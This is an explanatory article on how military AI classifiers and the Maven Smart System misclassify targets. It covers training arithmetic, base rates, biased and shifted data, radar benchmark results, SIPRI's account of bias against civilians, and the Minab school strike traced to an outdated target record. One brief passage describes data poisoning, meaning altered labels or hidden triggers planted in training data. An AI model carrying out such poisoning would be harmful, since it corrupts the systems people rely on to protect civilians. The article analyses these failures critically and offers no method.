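# Data poisoning, bias and provenance in coalition military AI: how corrupted data produces misclassification

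## From sensor data to a label: how a military classifier works

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort data from their sensors and databases. The basic tool is the classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image of a vehicle, to one of a set of categories (tank, truck, school, launcher). A misclassification occurs when the model assigns an object to the wrong category. This can result from a weak model, a blurred picture, or data that is biased, incomplete, out of date or deliberately corrupted. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a model learns. The problem grows in a coalition, a group of states that operate together under a standing alliance such as NATO or for one operation, because partners who share data and models also share the faults in them. These risks explain the interest in provenance, the record of where data came from,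 who handled it and what they did to it.

Armed forces use such software because they have too much material for analysts to review. In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from the company's satellites. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, judges classifiers well suited to a core role in intelligence, surveillance and targeting over the next decade.

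### From an image to a trained model

When a drone films a truck-mounted missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood, its camera records the scene as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. The grid doesn't mark which pixels belong to the launcher and which to the trees. To teach a model the difference, a person draws a box around the vehicle and assigns it a category, called a label. The model learns from a collection of labelled examples, called its training data.

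Labelled military images are scarce, and the sets that exist can be narrow. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) lists the contents of MSTAR, a collection of radar images that researchers have used since the 1990s. MSTAR holds between 233 and 299 training images of each of eleven objects, including a T-72 tank, a howitzer, a bulldozer and a plain geometric test shape. The list gives one serial number for each type, so the 299 training images labelled "T-72" all show a single tank. The test images show the same tank from an angle two degrees lower, so a good test score is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise any other T-72.

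Training makes many small corrections to the model. For each image, the model produces one number per category, scaled so that the numbers add up to one. Suppose that early in training the launcher image yields 0.2 for launcher, 0.7 for truck and 0.1 for tank. The training software then computes an error, commonly the negative logarithm of the number for the labelled category. The label here is "launcher", so the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The software slightly adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, to reduce the error. Once the launcher number reaches 0.9, the error is about 0.1.

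After many passes over many images, the weights encode whatever patterns best predict the labels. These may include the launch rails and the number of axles, or snow on the ground if someone photographed all the launchers in winter. Training cannot check a label against the actual vehicle, so if the annotator had typed "truck", the same arithmetic would have pushed the model just as strongly towards "truck".

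### Detection and classification

Detection determines whether and where an object is present, and classification identifies what it is. Many current models do both in one pass, drawing a box around each object and giving a probability for each category.

*Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) sets out four levels of target acquisition for the US Army. Detection means deciding that an object deserves a closer look, without yet assuming that it is military. Classification, in the Army's narrow sense, tells tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition tells a tank from a personnel carrier, and identification names the model, such as a T-80. None of the levels confirms whose vehicle it is. Machine-learning engineers call the last three levels classification, so a "vehicle classifier" may do anything from separating tracked vehicles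 from wheeled ones to naming the exact model.

A classifier can assign only the categories in its training data, however detailed those are. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detector on 3,316 video frames of military scenes at sites in France and Norway, in which people had marked 10,683 persons and vehicles, including T-72s. The models had been trained on civilian images and had no category for a tank, so the researchers had to merge everything into "person" and "vehicle". In one of the civilian datasets, "vehicle" included bicycles, boats and aeroplanes. Even on this easier task, the best model only approached 30% average precision, where 100% would mean finding every object without a false alarm. They concluded that training on military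 images remains crucial.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Now suppose training has finished and a second drone films a launcher on a road. The model returns 0.83 for launcher, 0.15 for truck and 0.02 for tank. The 0.83 is the confidence score, which indicates how strongly the model favors its answer. Answers with a score of 0.83 are not necessarily right 83% of the time. How closely the scores match the share of right answers is called the model's calibration, and engineers have to measure it separately.

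Someone must also choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports an answer or a user acts on it. This launcher appears on an operator's screen at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9, where the failure to report a real launcher is a false negative. A false positive is the opposite error, such as reporting a fuel truck as a launcher. Lowering the threshold makes the system report more of the real launchers, but also more fuel trucks. The right setting depends on the consequences of each error. A unit that fears a launch within minutes may accept many false alarms if each leads only to a closer look, but the same setting would be reckless if a strike followed.

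The expected number of false alarms depends on how common launchers are, which is independent of the model. In a hypothetical district, 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers. The model finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Flagged as launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

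Of the 68 alarms, 19 are right, which is 28%. Yet the model has sorted 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate. A model that never raised an alarm would score 98%. Most of the alarms are false because only 20 of the vehicles are launchers. The model correctly flags 95% of those, which gives 19 true alarms, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which gives 49 false ones. If half the vehicles were launchers, the same model would raise 475 true alarms and 25 false ones, and 95% of its alarms would be right.

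In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *s* the share of launchers that the model finds and *f* the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Statisticians call *p* the base rate. Test sets tend to hide its effect. MSTAR has between 195 and 274 test images of each object, a mix not found on any real road, so error rates from such a test are little help in predicting how many alarms in the field will be correct without a realistic *p*.

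### From a label to a commander

A second classifier can filter out most of the false alarms. If a radar classifier with the same error rates examined the 68 flagged vehicles, it would on average confirm 18 of the 19 launchers and two or three of the 49 others, so about 88% of the doubly confirmed alarms would be right. This figure assumes that the two classifiers err independently. If both learned from the same mislabelled examples, or one decoy fools both, the second confirmation adds much less than it seems to.

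In a step called fusion, software matches the drone's detection with radar returns, intercepted signals and database entries, then puts one symbol on a map showing a launcher, its position and the time. Matching is harder when allies use different categories or thresholds. The fused report that reaches a commander no longer shows the pixels or the runner-up category, and often omits the score. Kunertova notes that relying on such data-driven pictures can narrow what commanders perceive and constrain their choices.

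The software that carries the report this far is a decision-support system, which gathers and ranks information for a human who decides. The best known is the Maven Smart System. CSIS distinguishes it from Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and whose products include automatic target recognition, meaning classifiers of the kind described above. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the output of those classifiers alongside other information. Its main contractor is the data company Palantir, and US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A potential target appears on screen inside a yellow box. Analysts review and validate the label, and a user can then compare aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen.

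Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported from a conference of defence officials that the Pentagon had about 50,000 Maven users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. One official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that the US Marine Corps expanded its Maven licences on 1 October.

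NATO bought its own version for Allied Command Operations in March 2025, as NCIA announced in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). A NATO admiral told Janes (2026) that the alliance was rolling it out to all its operational headquarters. Poland, the newest national buyer, signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million on 27 November 2026. Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026) quotes the defence minister's assurance that Poland alone will own the data it puts into the system.

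CSIS argues that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of analytical rigour. Its evidence is mainly about output. In US exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the output of one that had drawn on more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not show how many labels were wrong. IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems can lead to target misidentification even where a human remains formally in control.

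### Language models in the same system

Maven also contains large language models. A vehicle classifier learns from labelled pictures and returns a category with a score, whereas a language model learns from web text, books and code and returns prose. CSIS reports that the language models in Maven answer analysts' questions, search for patterns across thousands of detections and help to develop courses of action.

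Until 2026 the Pentagon's Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon moved Maven to other suppliers after a dispute over limits on military use, as its technology chief confirmed in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and application developers choose among them, according to *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026). NATO's version supports models from Mistral and Meta. Two allies could therefore feed identical detections to different language models and get different summaries.

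The two kinds of model also call for different checks. An operator can, in principle, verify that a vehicle is a launcher, and engineers can retrain a faulty classifier. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, considers this ordinary standard of reliability adequate for classifiers but finds trust harder to justify for language models that analyse intelligence or plan operations. A paragraph about an enemy's intentions has no single right label to compare it with. If a classifier wrongly labels a vehicle "launcher" and passes on only that word, without the image, the language model also has little information with which to detect the error. The two kinds of model are starting to overlap, since the 2026 MSTAR study pairs its radar images with captions for a language model that takes images as input.

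### Where bad data enters

Bias and gaps enter the data before training, when people decide what to photograph and how to label it. If every picture of a launcher comes from one test range, the model learns only how launchers look there, and that limit affects all its later classifications. Kunertova warns that poor labels and biased datasets can make some classes of object invisible to a system, or cause misclassification at critical ranges.

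Poisoning also affects the model through its training data, but an adversary does it deliberately, by changing labels or planting a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave later. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy.

Decoys and false signals alter the sensor data a system receives during use, so they can cause errors even when the training set and weights are sound. A well-trained classifier that receives a good image of an inflatable launcher will probably label it a launcher, with a high score.

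Outdated records typically enter at the fusion stage. The classifier may label a building or vehicle correctly while the database entry paired with it describes what was there years ago. For an alliance, the remedy depends partly on access to data. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* cautions that members may base decisions on old or irrelevant information if they cannot access and share relevant data when they need it.

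## Biased and incomplete training data

A classifier can misclassify a vehicle even if nobody has tampered with the classifier and its software works as designed, often because the training data has gaps or is skewed. Bias is systematic error that comes from how people collected, labelled or used the data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use, as when a model trained on summer images has to work in snow.

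### How a low average error hides failures

Training reduces the average error over all the training images. If *p*ᵢ is the model's score for the correct label of image *i*, and there are *N* images, the training software looks for weights that make this quantity small:

average error = (−ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ − … − ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Training minimises the average error across all images, so a condition that appears in few of them has little influence on the result. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 training images show vehicles in summer and 20 show them in snow. One version of a model has an error of 0.10 on each summer image and 0.50 on each snow image, which averages 0.108. A second version has errors of 0.08 and 1.40, which averages 0.106. Training favours the second version because its average is lower, although its typical score for the right label in snow is only about 0.25, compared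 with 0.61 for the first. If there are no snow images at all, the average includes no snow errors, and training sets no limit on how badly the model does in snow.

An ordinary test may not reveal the problem, because engineers usually take the test data from the same collection as the training data. If 2% of the test images show snow, a model that misclassifies all of them can still score 98%.

### Changes of place, angle and weather

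Maven's early history has several examples of errors linked to biased or incomplete training data. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that in Somalia in 2017 the algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

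Other press figures on Maven's accuracy are hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings, one week into the first combat trials. Press reports of later tests put Maven at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. None of these figures comes with a list of the objects, a description of the weather or the rule for counting a success, so they can't show whether the software got better or worse. In one test on recorded video, Maven found a shepherd in less than a second, while an analyst had taken 40 seconds. But long after its deployment in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still made ten false detections per square kilometre, or about 1,000 in an area ten kilometres on a side.

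Controlled experiments show more clearly which changes matter. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew radars on drones over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. They recorded each type from all sides and at several depression angles (how steeply the radar points down), then trained classifiers on some conditions and tested them on others. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models. ConvNeXt is a general image network, and SARATR-X is a network pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

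| What changed | Training images | Test images | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 70% of all images | Other 30% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | X band | Ku band | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | One setting | Other settings | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, small change | 15° | 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Depression angle, large change | 15° | 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% |
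| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | One sixth of the circle | The rest | 21.1% | 26.4% |
| Surroundings | Sandstone, bare soil | City, factory, woodland | 16.5% | 19.5% |

Some of these tests also left fewer images to train on, which could explain part of the drop, but not most of it. The polarisation test and the depression-angle tests all used 24,361 training images, yet accuracy stayed above 80% when the polarisation changed and fell to about 21% at the steepest angle. Both models performed fairly well with a different radar setting but badly with a different view or place. The best of the ten models that Liu and colleagues tested reached only 33.6% in new surroundings.

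The same problem affects images from ordinary cameras. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, and they link these differences to video quality. The results suggest that a classifier's average accuracy over several videos would be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. They are not an estimate of accuracy in Ukraine generally, because three videos are a small sample and neighbouring frames look alike.

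### Rare categories

The arithmetic that hides snow also hides categories with few training images, such as launchers among many trucks. A category can also be common overall but missing under one condition. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on the ATRNet-STAR synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types at depression angles of 15° and 60°, and on ten others at 15° only, then tested it at 60°. Shaya ran the test four times, leaving a different ten types out of the 60° training images each time, so that each type was left out once. The network correctly identified about 69% of the test images of the 30 types and 9% of those of the other ten, and it assigned 89.5% of the images of the other ten to one of the 30.

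The missing types did better, at 22% accuracy, when none of the 40 types had training images at 60°. Adding those images for 30 types therefore made the network worse at identifying the rest. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to treat the look of a steep image as evidence for those 30 types. An analyst watching the network at that angle would mostly see right answers, but a vehicle of a missing type would be labelled as one of the 30. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, although the published figures include only counts of the answers, not the scores attached to them.

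### When the proportions change

Developers often collect or repeat images of rare categories until every category has the same number. The model then makes fewer mistakes on the rare categories, but its scores reflect these artificial proportions.

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of military and civilian trucks assigns an 80% probability of "military" to a truck on a road. That 80% is well calibrated for the mixture in the training data, but only 5% of the trucks on this road are military. The correct probability for this road is easiest to calculate using odds, the probability of "military" divided by the probability of "civilian".

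- The model's score of 80% equals odds of 0.80 / 0.20, or 4 to 1.
- The odds in the training data, before anyone looks at the truck, were 0.50 / 0.50, or 1 to 1. The truck's appearance has therefore multiplied the odds by 4.
- The odds on the road, before anyone looks, are 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19.
- Multiplying these by 4 gives 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 19), or about 17%.

A count gives the same result. Of 1,000 trucks on the road, 50 are military and 950 civilian. If 40% of the military trucks and 10% of the civilian ones look like this one, that makes 20 military and 95 civilian trucks, and 20 of 115 is 17%. For any model and place, the rule is:

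odds in use = model's odds × (odds in the place of use / odds in the training data)

For the true probability to reach 80% on this road, the truck's appearance would have to multiply the odds by 76, and the model's score would have to be 98.7%. Most trucks scoring just above an 80% threshold would therefore be civilian, even though that threshold seemed cautious during testing.

The correction requires a reasonable estimate of the 5%, which may change within days as an army moves. It also requires military and civilian trucks to each look the same on the road as in the training data. If local farmers drive old army trucks, the appearance no longer multiplies the odds by 4, and correcting the proportions won't fix the score.

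### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

A model that relies on the snow around a launcher instead of the launcher itself has a problem that engineers call shortcut learning.

Shaya measured how much of a radar classifier's score could come from the background. Shaya trained one network on whole images, another on images with a blank square over the vehicle, and a third on images showing only the vehicle and the area just around it. In the older MSTAR collection, the square covered everything except a 16-pixel-wide strip along the edges.

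| Images | Whole image | Vehicle hidden | Background hidden | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same surroundings | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new surroundings | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network that was never shown the vehicle correctly identified it in nearly three quarters of the MSTAR images. A network given only the position of the blank square covering the vehicle was right 5.2% of the time on ATRNet-STAR, so the position revealed very little. As Shaya recounts, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that MSTAR's training and test images contain identical ground, which several recognition methods exploited.

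These results show that the background contains enough information to identify many vehicles, but not, by themselves, that a network given the whole image relies on it. The test in new surroundings is better evidence of that, because hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. The network had apparently learned links between places and vehicles that no longer held. But it was still wrong more than two thirds of the time with the background hidden, so those links explain only part of the failure.

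Shaya found that SARATR-X relied less on the vehicle than ConvNeXt did, even though it had been trained on more radar images. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, about four to six points above ConvNeXt. The two scored almost the same on whole images, so a buyer who compared only those scores would have missed the difference.

### Labels that carry assumptions

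The labels in these radar experiments are probably reliable. Liu and colleagues had records of which vehicle stood where, and 14 people annotated the images while two others checked their work. War footage rarely comes with such records, so annotators have to identify vehicles by eye. If they label every truck with a canvas cover "military", the model learns to treat a canvas cover as a sign of a military vehicle. Testing won't expose the mistake if the same people labelled the test images, because the wrong answer will be marked correct. Allied annotators may also follow different national labelling rules.

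Some labels depend on facts that no image contains. In 2019, on the night US forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the label "vehicle" contained no information about who was in it.

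### SIPRI's three sources of bias

Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) have studied how such problems affect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two meanings of "bias". The neutral meaning covers any skew, such as a self-driving car performing better in London because its data came from there. The other covers only systematic and unfair skew for or against groups of people. SIPRI's 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, adopts the second meaning. A launcher classifier that fails in snow is therefore biased only in the neutral sense.

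SIPRI identifies three sources of this unfair bias, one of which is society, whose inequalities shape the records from which models learn. Developers might, for example, assume that all protected religious buildings look like Western churches. Blanchard and Bruun add that even an accurate dataset can be biased. If two districts hold equal numbers of armed cells but drones watched one far more closely, the strike records will correctly show more strikes there, and a model may learn that people in that district are more dangerous.

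Bias can also enter during data processing and development. Developers often need a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something they can't measure directly. Raised arms may serve as a proxy for surrender, or movement in an armed group for being a fighter. Each proxy contains an assumption about how people behave.

Bias can also arise when a system is used in conditions its developers didn't expect. A model trained on rural data may do badly in a city, and a long war can change the population. According to figures cited by SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16% in peacetime to 30% during a conflict, so pre-war data may be out of date. A system that learns from its users' choices may also pick up their prejudices.

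### Telling civilians from combatants

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants. According to SIPRI, a biased system may misidentify civilians as targets, or it may fail to detect them, leading a commander to underestimate how many people an attack would hurt.

Misidentification is most likely where fighters wear no uniform, since the system has to rely on behaviour. Bruun and Bo, summarising SIPRI's findings for an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, give the example of prepaid phone cards. A developer might treat them as a sign of an enemy fighter, but migrant workers may use them too. Men who carry rifles together may be hunting or celebrating. Buildings are also hard to classify when, unlike a weapons depot, they become military only through their use, such as a house serving as a temporary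 command post. A model trained on little local data might mistake a religious gathering for military activity.

Gaps in the data cause systems to miss people. A detector trained without images of people in wheelchairs may miss them. A system that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present may undercount those without phones.

Surrender combines several of these problems. It is rare in the data, its gestures vary between cultures, and a mistake can lead to an unlawful attack on someone who has surrendered. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would limit autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, to attacking objects that are military by nature. For decision-support systems, SIPRI wants users to have time to check each recommendation against other sources.

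SIPRI's evidence consists of published literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, so it shows how such errors could occur but does not measure their rate. The mechanisms are plausible given the vehicle test results, but nobody can infer from a radar benchmark how often a system would mistake a hunter for a fighter.

Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, calls SIPRI's account of bias helpful and adds that developers could also deliberately program a system to target people with certain characteristics. Acheson points to *+972 Magazine*'s reporting on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source told the magazine that the human check took about 20 seconds and amounted to confirming that the target was male. If that account is right, better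 training data alone would not have solved the problem, because the people in charge had chosen to accept sex as a sufficient check.

### Whether more data helps

More data helps when it resembles the conditions of use. In a test with similar training and testing conditions, Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The same gain therefore requires more additional images as the dataset grows. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 images improves accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

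Armed forces may not have kept the images they need for training. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven's developers wanted to build a submarine detector but learned that the US Navy wiped the hard drives on its P-8 patrol aircraft after each mission. Allies can fill some gaps by pooling their data.

When training data lacks the conditions a network will face, images close to those conditions help more than varied ones. Shaya trained networks on 230 radar images of each vehicle type and varied only the depression angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% when it was 30° away and 26% when it was 45° away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help. In tests at 45°, a network trained only on images at 30° scored 71.0%, while one trained on a mix of 15° and 30° scored 63.9%, because the mix had fewer images at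 30°. Shaya didn't test whether a larger collection, with plenty of images at every angle, would change this.

Synthetic data is another common remedy. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to find and name 15 types of military vehicle. The training data combined a few real photographs with pictures rendered from 3D models and pictures from an AI image generator. The table gives average precision on 449 real test photographs.

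| Training images | With 8 real photographs per type | With 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and 3D-rendered | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| All three | 79.1% | 88.4% |

The 3D-rendered pictures alone, 150 per type, gave only 26.6%, far less than eight real photographs did. Combining them with real photographs added about 15 points when real photographs were scarcest and about 5 when there were 24. On this evidence, synthetic images are a useful supplement to a small collection of real photographs but a poor substitute for one.

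The experiment is less informative about unfamiliar conditions, because the real training and test photographs both came from the web and mostly showed vehicles close up. When the researchers made the image generator produce more varied viewpoints, the detector improved clearly with eight real photographs per vehicle type, but little or not at all with 24. They suspect that the generator's usual frontal close-ups already matched the test photographs. A test set with the same gaps as the training set can't show whether added variety would help in the field. The researchers also labelled each generated picture as the vehicle they had requested, so a badly drawn howitzer would still enter the training data as a howitzer.

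SIPRI recommends using data from the place where a system will operate, but points out that this reduces privacy. An armed force has to watch the population more closely to represent local dress, movement and family life accurately. Developers also may not know in advance where the system will be used, particularly if they build on a general model from a private company.

When engineers can't obtain the missing data, they can still look for the conditions in which a model fails. Alblas and colleagues tested software that automates this search. It groups test images by surroundings and uses a language model to describe what each group has in common, so that engineers can see whether errors cluster in, say, snow or smoke. The method worked on photographs of dogs with artificially added faults such as blur and rain. On military images, however, the descriptions of different groups overlapped,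 and the researchers concluded that the method can't yet replace human inspection.

Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard for radar. The system records the angle of each image, so it can compare that angle with those of the nearest training images of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. This requires only a record of the angles in the training data, not a better classifier. The check would not catch unfamiliar camouflage or a missing turret, because neither affects the recorded angle.

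## Outdated records: the Minab school strike

A target can also be miscategorized without a classifier. An analyst may correctly record a building as a military site, but the entry becomes wrong if the building's use changes and nobody updates the record. This appears to have happened in Minab, a town in southern Iran, where missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. US records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

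### The strike

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence points strongly to a US missile. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that an internal military investigation had preliminarily reached that conclusion. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, which only the United States has fired in this war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

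Counts of the dead vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent. According to Shalev, Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, and independent investigators put it at 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, from at least two missiles. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, counts three missiles and puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

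In September, a UN fact-finding mission announced that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The mission concluded that the United States had deliberately targeted the building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had hit it by accident (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). That conclusion is compatible with an outdated record, because planners can deliberately target a building and hit it precisely while being wrong about what it is.

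### How the building changed

The school stood on land that had once been part of an IRGC naval compound. In an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), The Washington Post used satellite images to show that walls divided the school from the base by 2015 and that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible by 2017. Further walls went up in 2022 around what is now a medical clinic.

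Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises Bloomberg's own investigation, published in September 2026. Bloomberg reported that the walls and entrances were in place "by around 2017" and that images from the following year showed brightly painted structures, a football field and assembly areas. The two sets of dates don't conflict, because a satellite image can show only that a wall existed by the day of the picture. The school was also no secret, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

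The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls, entrances and play area were already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone looking only at that image beside an entry reading "IRGC facility" could still mistake a walled yard for part of a base. The change is much easier to see next to an older image, and Albergotti similarly argues that reviewers who did not compare images over time had little reason to doubt the entry.

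### The 2019 note and the target database

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database.

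That database is MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database, which dates from the 1980s. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees it, and much of its content still depends on manual entry. The agency plans to replace it with a more automated system called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed to long-standing deficiencies. According to the same report, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

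Several accounts repeat the story of the note, but they may share one origin. The Decoder says Bloomberg questioned the DIA, which suggests that the Los Angeles Times was carrying Bloomberg's work. Bloomberg's September investigation also describes the note. Senator Tim Kaine raised it in a July letter to the defence secretary, but the letter cites public reporting as its basis (Kaine, 2026). The Pentagon has not published the note or confirmed what it said. "Changes at the site" could mean anything from a new wall to the site's conversion into a school, and those two changes would have called for very different responses.

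Kaine's letter also states that the military kept revalidating the school as a target. Whether revalidation protects against old data depends on what the reviewer consults. If the reviewer only checks that the entry is complete and then confirms it, the entry gains a recent review date, but the evidence behind it is no newer. Signed, dated records of each piece of evidence would at least show that the evidence is older than the review.

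It is also unclear what the entry covered. The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* assumes that the whole compound had a single number in MIDB from the years when all of it was military. In that case, an analyst would have had to split the entry to remove the school, which takes more work than correcting a word. People familiar with the operation gave a different account in March, relayed by Newser. They said the military had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with a nearby arms depot. Both accounts could be true if the compound and the building had separate entries. But if the building had its own entry as a factory, someone had made a mistake about that building, and the age of the record alone would not explain the error.

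### How errors accumulate with age

A database needs no tampering to become less accurate. If a share *c* of the listed sites changes use each year and nobody updates the entries, the share that is wrong after *t* years is:

share out of date = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*

If *c* is 2%, about 13% of the entries are wrong after seven years and about 33% after 20 years. A list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old data would then have about 130 wrong entries. Most of these errors might endanger no one, for example if a listed depot has since been abandoned, but no one can tell from the calculation which entry is now a school.

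A fresh check that catches nine in ten of these errors would leave about 13, but one that relies on the same old entry would catch none, however many people repeated it. The 2% figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one for US target lists.

### Warnings and optional vetting

Planners could have missed the 2019 note because the tool was unlinked, but that doesn't explain why they trusted old data in general. CNN reported in July that they had been told not to. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the platform used to develop targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence. The sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to reverify the intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. Common Dreams adds that the messages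 went to senior military officials shortly before the attack.

These are two different failures. In the first, the information existed but the people who needed it could not see it, and linking the databases would help. In the second, people saw that the data was old and went ahead, which a better database would not prevent. An alert about age is also a much weaker warning than a note about a particular building. If a large part of the target list was old, planners may have seen so many alerts that one on Minab did not stand out. CNN's sources were anonymous, and their account does not establish whether the Minab entry had an alert.

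US doctrine addresses this problem with an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for first-day strikes in a new campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them.

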